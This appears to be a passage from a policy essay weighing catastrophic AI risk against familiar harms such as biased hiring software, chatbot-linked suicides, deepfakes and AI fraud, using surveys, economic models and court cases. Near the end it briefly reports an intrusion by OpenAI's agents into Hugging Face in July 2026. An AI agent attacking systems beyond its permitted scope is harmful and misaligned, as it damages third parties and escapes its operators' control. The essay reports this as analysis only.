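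The survey by Saeri and colleagues also supports Frazier's ranking less than its headline figures suggest. The experts rated dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent) and weapons and cyberattacks as the most likely to cause a catastrophe, but they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing one. False or misleading information, which Frazier would class as familiar, scored 12.8 per cent. If a catastrophe from false or misleading information were as large and as tractable as one from weapons and cyberattacks, the budget equation would give weapons and cyberattacks only 55 of 100 units.

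The same experts also estimated that "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent, and of one caused by competition between developers from about 17 to 7 per cent. The drops were generally larger for the more dangerous risks. This might be because those risks are easier to reduce, or because they started higher and had further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They also left the measures undefined, so each expert may have had different ones in mind.

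The Forecasting Research Institute's figures support Frazier more strongly. Suppose the risk in the median forecasts for 2100 is spread evenly over the years, and a catastrophe kills a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people. The expected loss is then around 9,000 American lives a year with slow progress and 48,000 with rapid progress. If familiar harms kill 1,000 people a year and are equally tractable, these losses would justify 72 and 89 units. But the result depends just as much on the number of deaths from familiar harms. If that number were 10,000 a year, the shares would drop to 49 and 66. The forecasts also cover every way AI could cause a catastrophe, including some that Frazier's programme would not address.

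Other surveys ask about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers who were asked such a question in 2023, with no time limit, gave a mean of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question before it began, which shows how much the result depends on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts' answers shift substantially with the wording and that nobody has a track record on this kind of prediction. Language models agree with one another much more closely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 of them gave a median of 10 per cent, with most answers between 3.5 and 15.8. Their agreement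 is weak evidence, since they were presumably trained on many of the same published estimates.

Extinction may also be the wrong outcome for a government to measure. Breakthrough Journal cites a RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, although hundreds of millions could die.

### Acting on a number that nobody knows

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and concerned experts put it at 25 per cent. In the budget model with equal tractability, this 250-fold disagreement about *p* moves the best share by 55 units, more than half the budget.

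When experts disagree about *p*, expected loss depends on the average of their probabilities, not the average of the shares those probabilities imply. Suppose officials trust two experts equally, one of whom puts *p* at 0.01 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. Separately, their estimates give shares of 27 and 73, with a midpoint of 50. The average of the two probabilities is about 0.5 per cent, which gives a share of 66. When a large loss is at stake, the more pessimistic estimate has more influence on the result unless officials have good reason to trust it less. A sceptic therefore has to discredit the high estimates, because adding a low one changes the result little.

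Lohn objects that a single probability conceals how little anyone knows. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six, and a sensible guess is one in three. Lohn calls the supported figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

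Two experts who both say 25 per cent may therefore mean different things. One might be 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain that there will be none. The other might have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent. The difference matters to an official with a budget mostly because money can reduce ignorance. The second expert's answer is a much stronger argument for paying for tests, incident reports and research, even though it implies the same expected loss.

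### Fat tails and very small probabilities

The model also assumes that the novel disaster can have only one size. Real disasters vary, and the largest may matter more than all the rest. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) develops this argument for global warming. From 22 studies and an adjustment for gases that warming itself would release, he inferred a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", which was part of his point. Nobody has observed warming close to this scale, so the data cannot rule it out, and uncertainty about how the climate works leaves a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

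How much the largest disasters contribute to the expected loss of life depends on how quickly likelihood falls with size. If a disaster ten times as deadly is one tenth as likely, each tenfold range of deaths, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, contributes equally to the expected loss. Among disasters that kill between a thousand and eight billion people, those that kill more than a million then account for more than half of that loss. If a disaster ten times as deadly is only one hundredth as likely, they account for about a thousandth. An analyst could safely ignore them only in the second case, and AI has no record of large disasters from which anyone could tell which case applies.

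Weitzman's formal result is more drastic. Under his assumptions, which include some aversion to risk, society would give up an unlimited amount of present consumption to guard against the tail. To get a finite answer, he had to bound how bad the loss of civilisation would be, and he conceded that the results then depend critically on that bound. Nordhaus (2010), also a climate economist, replied that the result holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on risk aversion. For AI, the number of deaths cannot exceed the population, so the expected number is finite. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born could put the loss far higher.

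One objection is that if size can make up for any lack of probability, whoever describes the largest disaster gets the budget. Suppose someone persuades a committee that a certain machine has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80,000 lives a year, and the machine gets 94 units under the model. Someone else could then claim the same 94 units for a different machine.

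One reply is that the committee has to know not only the expected loss but also what its spending would achieve, which nobody can say for an invented machine. The evidence for a danger matters too. OpenAI's framework requires a causal path to the harm, and Breakthrough Journal, which is sceptical of catastrophe forecasts, argues that analysts should examine the actual pathways and the assumptions behind the mathematics. The committee could also ignore every danger whose probability is below some minimum. That rule is simple, but an interested party could get around it by dividing one danger into many, each below the minimum.

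Other regulators already work with very small probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. To compare the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2030 with these British limits, one can spread them over five years and assume that a catastrophe kills a tenth of people. A given person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is then about 1.6 in 100,000 a year with slow progress, between the two limits, and about 2 in 10,000 a year with rapid progress, twice the upper limit.

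The objection about tiny probabilities is therefore weaker against these estimates than against a one in 100,000 chance of extinction. The comparison is rough because nuclear engineers can study components and past failures, while AI experts are mostly guessing. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions, but would use them to help choose capability thresholds.

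### Losses that nobody can undo

Permanence should be considered separately from size, because familiar harms are often permanent too. A teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot is as final as a death in a pandemic. But governments have less chance to learn from a rare disaster in time to reduce the harm. If a harm kills 1,000 people every year, officials can study the first year's cases and prevent some of the next year's. If a single event causes most of the loss, correcting the policy afterwards achieves little.

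Economists have studied how to make irreversible decisions under uncertainty since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the standard example, a government must decide whether to let a developer build on wild land. If it waits, it may learn how much people value the land, and it can still allow building later. Once the land is built on, anything the government learns comes too late to reverse the decision. A government that ignores the chance to learn will undervalue preservation by an amount economists call quasi-option value.

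In that case the irreversible step is an action. Releasing a model's weights is a close equivalent in AI governance, because a company cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. But Frazier mostly fears that governments will fail to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extend the argument to failures to act, using the example of a polluted lake. Past a critical point, the trout may never return, even if the water becomes clean again. A government can relax early pollution controls that prove unnecessary, but it cannot bring back the fish if it waits too long.

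Preparing for a danger can be worthwhile even when a full safeguard is not. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would cost $100 billion if it were. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a full safeguard costing $20 billion is not worth buying now. But suppose the government could spend $3 billion on preparation now and finish the safeguard for $17 billion later, once it knows whether the danger is real. The expected cost would then be $3 billion plus a tenth of $17 billion, or $4.7 billion, which is less than the $10 billion expected loss it would avoid.

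The argument therefore favours inexpensive steps that keep options open, but it does not justify giving novel threats most of the budget. It also has two conditions that weaken the case for heavy regulation. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. Some knowledge about AI comes only from building and using it, so a ban on development would delay that knowledge. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Among Frazier's proposals, a stockpile of tests for engineered organisms would be easy to abandon if the danger faded, but limits built into every advanced chip would be much harder to undo.

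### How long safeguards take

Preparing early matters only if a government cannot build its defences after the danger becomes clear. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons to think it cannot. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly. The group, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to warrant rules. They also wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention and that frontier rules should complement efforts to address them.

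Experience since then partly supports the concern. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for new processes to set safety standards. Almost three years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management standards still predated frontier models and that the field lacked a stable scientific consensus. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally that AI advances in months while regulatory institutions struggle to keep up.

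Other controls are much faster. On 12 June 2026, the American government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The company had already released the models, and the government apparently did not wait for a new statute. Technical standards do take years, and vaccine capacity and backup control systems probably do too, because they require buildings, equipment and trained staff. But a government can restrict access quickly if it already has the legal power and people who can judge a model.

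People also disagree about how much time remains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts who assume that artificial general intelligence will arrive give a median date of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Their definition requires the system to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent dangers while they learn about existential risk. But a model can be dangerous in one field long before it meets that definition of general intelligence, as OpenAI judged Astra to be when it designated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

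A long lead time is a special reason to start early on a novel threat when the danger is small now but growing, because a government that waits until the danger is large will be unprotected while it builds its defenses. If the yearly chance of disaster is constant, a long lead time does not by itself make the threat more important, since a year's delay leads to as many expected deaths as a year's delay on a familiar harm that is equally large and equally easy to reduce.

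The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts can be read roughly as yearly rates. With slow AI progress, the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity about triples after 2030, from 0.016 to 0.046 per cent a year, so starting early on safeguards that take years to build could help. With rapid progress, the risk is already about 0.2 per cent a year before 2030 and stays near that level until 2050. A defence that takes five years to build would come too late for the early years of that risk, and the government would have to rely on controls it could impose quickly.

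## Whether existing law covers familiar harms but not novel ones

Frazier would move attention away from familiar harms because he thinks existing frameworks can largely address them "with modest adjustments". His argument also depends on existing law falling short on novel threats. By late 2026, courts and regulators had handled enough AI cases to test his claim about familiar harms on four examples: biased hiring software, self-harm linked to chatbots, fake intimate images and the inference of private facts. The law may forbid each of these while few victims can use it, so its wording and enforcement need separate tests.

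### Discrimination by hiring software

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans hiring discrimination based on race and sex, and later statutes cover age and disability. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine suits software well because the victim does not have to prove intent.

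The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 lawsuit against a company whose software screens job applicants. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Derek Mobley says that employers using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Because Workday was not the employer, it was unclear whether the existing statutes applied to it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed, without any change to the statutes by Congress, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those of disparate impact, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports. She later ruled that the age statute, as already written, protects applicants as well as employees,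 according to HR Dive.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent a class that could include millions. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed class and disband the group pursuing the age claim. It argued that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has proved that its tools assessed most of the applications. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at qualifications. Lin will hear arguments about the class in March 2027.

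States have added their own statutes. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has expressly banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The ban mostly repeats older law, but the notice requirement is new. Colorado went further in 2024, passing a law that required a duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. It repealed all three in May 2026, before they took effect, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Under the replacement, which starts in January 2027, a firm must disclose its use of an automated tool beforehand and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the original law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado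 governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### Chatbots and self-harm

Families who blame a chatbot for a child's death have sued mainly under negligence and product liability, two doctrines that judges developed long before AI. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage of the case. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the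 ideas in the conversations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app had caused his death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had broken the terms of use and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

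California has since passed two laws. AB 316 makes a modest change, preventing a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted autonomously. SB 243 makes a much larger one. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family may find it easier to show that a company had no protocol than that its design was defective, although the family must still link the violation to the injury. General consumer law had no close equivalent to this duty, which is the kind of AI-specific rule that Frazier hopes to avoid.

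### Intimate deepfakes

Older laws did not fully cover fake intimate images. Many "revenge porn" statutes applied only to real pictures, and a 1996 federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Even so, in August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used California's general unfair competition law to sue the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

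Nearly all states have banned intimate deepfakes, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The act does not give victims a right to sue, although Curl and Rozenshtein write that it does. In January 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would create one.

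The federal act covers the publication of images but not the tools used to make them. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real people in bulk and posted them on X. The act's removal duty was not due to take effect for another four months, and it applies only after a victim finds the image and complains. The European Union's amended AI Act goes further, banning AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The AI Act mainly regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, so it can apply to the company behind an "undressing" app, but a schoolboy who uses the app on a classmate's photograph still falls under national criminal law.

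Frazier is roughly right about the wording of the law on intimate images, since legislators mostly extended existing offences. The same approach has failed for political deepfakes. Federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws because, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain, the laws were so broad that they could deter parody and satire.

### Inferred facts

Frazier makes an exception for inferred facts, which he thinks rules built on notice and consent "simply cannot address". Some legislators have addressed them by defining protected data to include inferences. California's privacy act treats inferences that a company draws to profile a consumer as personal information, and an amendment, AB 1008, clarifies that the act covers personal information in an AI system's output. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 includes health information that a company derives from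 other data, so a shop there that infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant now needs a legal basis for doing so, usually her consent. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation get the same protection as a direct statement of it.

Even a general statute has been of some use. In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a data broker, of unfairly selling conclusions about people's health, politics and religion drawn from their phones' locations. The FTC relied on its old power to stop unfair practices, and the company accepted restrictions on its use of sensitive location data.

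Frazier therefore seems too pessimistic about this exception. But the United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a customer's protection depends heavily on where she lives. Privacy laws also do little about private individuals, such as a jealous former partner using a chatbot, because they regulate organisations.

### Laws that few victims can use

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that many harmful uses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal. These laws help victims only if someone detects the violation, proves it and can afford to bring the case.

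The main obstacle in hiring is detecting the harm. A rejected applicant usually sees a short email and has no idea how the decision was made. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, suggest this may be why there have been so few lawsuits. Inferences about customers are even harder to detect, because the company makes them out of sight and the customer may notice only an unusually well-chosen advertisement. Victims of deepfakes often find out about them but may be unable to identify who made them.

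New York City tried to solve the detection problem with a law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025 the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. If officials catch only one violation in 17, a fine must be about 17 times the gain from the violation to deter a firm that cares only about money.

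Mobley's next difficulty was proof, for which the best evidence would be Workday's own bias tests or data on who applied and who was rejected. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes a May 2026 ruling that denied the plaintiffs both. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to Workday's customers, and the court found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Yet some of the outside organisations that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. The court did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing, which would make such evidence harder to obtain in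 future cases.

*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show how an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. In chatbot cases, the harder question is what caused the harm. Many things affect a teenager's mental health, and the company often holds the only full record of how the teenager used the product.

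The plaintiffs in the Workday case told the court in September 2026 that the case's expense and complexity would make individual suits unrealistic, according to Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the groups, their members would still have the right to sue individually but might never do so.

A public agency can bring cases that individuals cannot afford, but only if its leaders want to. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley early in the case, citing its guidance on hiring algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance was later deleted and that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The statute has not changed, and private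 plaintiffs still rely on disparate impact. Colorado's new law depends even more on one office. Companies must keep records for three years, which should make violations easier to prove, but only the attorney general can act on them, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

These gaps weaken the conclusion Frazier draws from his premise. He may be right that familiar harms need few new statutes. But regulatory attention also includes the investigators, test cases and audits that make existing law sufficient. If a government moves them to novel threats, existing law will no longer be sufficient.

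### Why damages may not deter a catastrophe

The claim that existing law fails to cover novel threats is also partly wrong. American laboratories must register before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. But Congress wrote these rules for laboratories and exports, so they offer limited control over a model that gives dangerous advice within the United States. Apart from the new state laws on frontier safety, much of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of lawsuits after harm occurs.

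Liability is attractive in principle because a developer knows more about its system than any official does. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm avoided, without waiting for a regulator to specify one. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this incentive fails for very large harms because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, but the firm's expected payment is only *p* multiplied by the smaller of *H* and *A*.

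Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $5 million because it can't pay more than its assets. Society should want a safeguard that would remove the risk for $20 million a year, but a developer that considers only its legal bill would not buy it.

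Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers covered the whole loss and charged more for dangerous systems, but no private insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. Insurers are reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks, partly because a single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

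Paying damages after the fact can replace lost wages or repair a network, but it can't help someone who has died. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore consider prevention more valuable for harms that are hard or impossible to reverse, though they warn that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict the harm and may be too broad. The judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes, also arises with familiar harms. The anonymous owner of a small "undressing" site may be unable to compensate a single victim, even though a large AI developer could pay for an accident costing several billion dollars.

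### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, so law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they collect them earlier, in cases over accidents small enough to compensate. If such an accident reveals that the developer also risked uninsurable harm, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

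In the example above, the developer's expected payment is $95 million a year too low. Suppose its systems also produce a near miss about once every ten years. An extra award of $950 million for each near miss would add $95 million a year to its expected payments and close the gap. The developer could pay the $950 million, and it would now gain by buying the $20 million safeguard.

The method depends on near misses being frequent compared with catastrophes. If near misses came once in 1,000 years, each award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer owns. It would have to be just as large if near misses came every ten years but the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent. The proposal therefore works least well for the most dangerous systems, although Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. It also fails if the catastrophe has a different cause from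 the smaller accidents, because precautions against those accidents would not prevent the catastrophe.

American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. If a near miss did $2 million of damage, an award of $950 million would be 475 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider the risk to them in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Weil's awards concern risk rather than past injury, so they might satisfy the second rule more easily than the first.

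The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of accident he has in mind, since it was a real intrusion that seems to have stopped far short of disaster. A jury applying his method would have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of hundreds. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Schwarcz and Wolff, who see limits to what liability and insurance can do for AI safety and would rather increase transparency. The two approaches could be combined, because people can sue over a near miss only if they know about it.

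### What is known about compliance costs

Frazier's fourth premise is that broad AI rules would burden useful products, especially those of small firms, but he gives no figures in The Regulatory Review. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on the uses of AI can deter adoption by raising costs for the businesses that use it, and they consider these rules often more onerous than rules on models. They don't measure the effect either. Soon after Colorado's 2024 law passed, the industry and the governor complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. The state repealed the law before anyone could observe its costs.

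The best-known estimates concern an early draft of the EU's AI Act. Researchers working for the European Commission estimated in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Much of that cost does not depend on the company's size, which supports Frazier's point about small firms. The lower figure is 19 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that earns €1 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns €1 billion.

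The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same research to predict that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Some of the original researchers objected that the main costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of the total, and that many firms already met some of the requirements. The Commission was proposing the law and the think tank opposed it, so both had an interest in the result. Nobody has been able to check their forecasts against firms' actual spending, because the EU has since delayed the high-risk duties.

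New York City's hiring law has been in force long enough to study, but weak compliance makes it a poor guide to cost, because a law that employers can largely ignore will appear to cost them little. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published bias audits. Some of the others may not have needed an audit, since the law lets employers judge whether it covers their tools.

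Costs also depend on how a law is drafted. Colorado's new law excludes spell-checkers, calculators, routine decisions and most general chatbots, so many of the products Frazier calls "boring AI" would probably never face its duties. An AI tutor would have to comply only if it influenced something like admission to a school. But the law doesn't exempt small businesses, and it removed the protection the 2024 version gave firms that followed a recognised risk-management framework. A small landlord who screens tenants with an automated tool may therefore have no way to avoid the law's duties, though they are lighter than those the 2024 law would have imposed on a large company.

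A fair comparison would include what happens without the rules. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told a House committee that states had legislated because AI was already harming their residents and Congress had failed to act (Branch 2025, *From Principles to Policy*). Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers initially pay for preventive rules and usually pass the cost to their customers, whereas victims bear the initial cost when the law relies on lawsuits. No estimate described here compares a small firm's compliance costs with the wages a wrongly rejected applicant loses.

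## The argument for putting familiar harms first

Frazier's opponents also have a positive case for giving familiar harms priority. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made an early version of this case in Scientific American in August 2023, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the open letter on extinction. They argued that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, rather than an imagined power to wipe out humanity. The alarm of September 2026 revived the argument. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) draws much the same contrast. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as "widespread and multiplying", though none involves a "digital demon that kills us all".

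The case rests on five premises:

1. Familiar harms injure more people now.
2. The evidence for them is firmer.
3. They fall on people with little power to protect themselves, and a government owes protection to those already being injured.
4. If they continue, they can accumulate until institutions collapse.
5. A focus on disaster suits the companies that governments are supposed to regulate.

### People injured now

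The clearest figures are for fraud. In 2025 the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime to the FBI, counted AI-related complaints for the first time. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all reported losses. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

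SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI agrees that it may be too low. Someone who wires money after hearing a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and many victims report nothing. But iTnews describes the complaints as ones that referenced AI, so the total may also include crimes that didn't involve it. A victim who paid for a trading robot that did not exist would probably mention AI, even if the thief used none.

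The best recent figures on intimate deepfakes concern children. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. UNICEF says that this many children "disclosed" the abuse, but the figure was scaled up, using population data, from surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries, the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in the sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 5 per cent. The surveys also cannot count children who don't know that an image of them exists.

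Police and charity statistics are harder to interpret. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reports that American cases of AI-linked child abuse rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children publishes the same numbers, but as counts of reports to its tipline. Technology companies send most of these reports, and one report does not mean one victim. The count passed a million in 2025, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse material while screening AI training data. The jump is therefore weak evidence of how many people were making fake images.

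Incident databases are meant to cover every kind of harm. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile mainly from press reports, recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The following year, the FBI received almost a hundred times that many AI-related complaints about online crime alone. The database misses harms that reporters don't hear about, such as the rejection of job applicants who never learn that software scored them. A single entry can represent one victim or thousands.

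Databases can overcount too. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to pick out events from news coverage, so it may list the same event twice or count an article that only discusses a danger. When newspapers cover AI more, the count can rise even if the harm does not. These databases are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but they are a poor basis for deciding which harm is most common.

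Even a perfect count of victims would not settle priorities, because the budget model divides attention according to expected loss, and a single catastrophe could cause more loss than decades of fraud. Money is also an unreliable measure of severity. In 2025, people under 20 reported 11,316 cases of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim, which are sometimes made with AI. Reported losses averaged about $115 per case, so ranking crimes by money lost would put sextortion near the bottom, even though the FBI describes victims whose shame and fear keep them from asking for help.

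A further objection is that these figures do not measure marginal risk, because criminals would probably have stolen some of the $893 million by older methods anyway. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent in 2025, after rises of about 49 per cent in 2022, 21 per cent in 2023 and 33 per cent in 2024. Any surge in fraud caused by AI is not yet visible in the total, although better defences against older scams could be hiding it.

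Assessing the harms of AI that does useful work requires a similar comparison. In autumn 2026 Sam Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* responded by listing possible consequences, including cancer misdiagnoses and pedestrian deaths. But doctors also misdiagnose cancer and human drivers also kill pedestrians, so knowing whether AI makes things worse requires knowing how many people would have died without it.

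This objection is weak for harms that replace nothing. A sexual image of a classmate has no benefit. Where there is a benefit, it often goes to someone other than the victim. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a related point when he said that Altman should not be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept. *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, an article in The Sociological Review, goes further and calls AI's social benefits speculative. That claim is hard to defend for AI in general now that so many people use it at work, but it is a fair challenge to any developer who asks the public to accept a particular harm.

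### Firmer evidence

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote in 2023 that AI systems with demonstrated harms are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real", in a passage quoted in Werd I/O's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. The comparison leaves out expected loss, but officials can find out whether their policies work on harms they can observe, which is a good reason to put those harms first.

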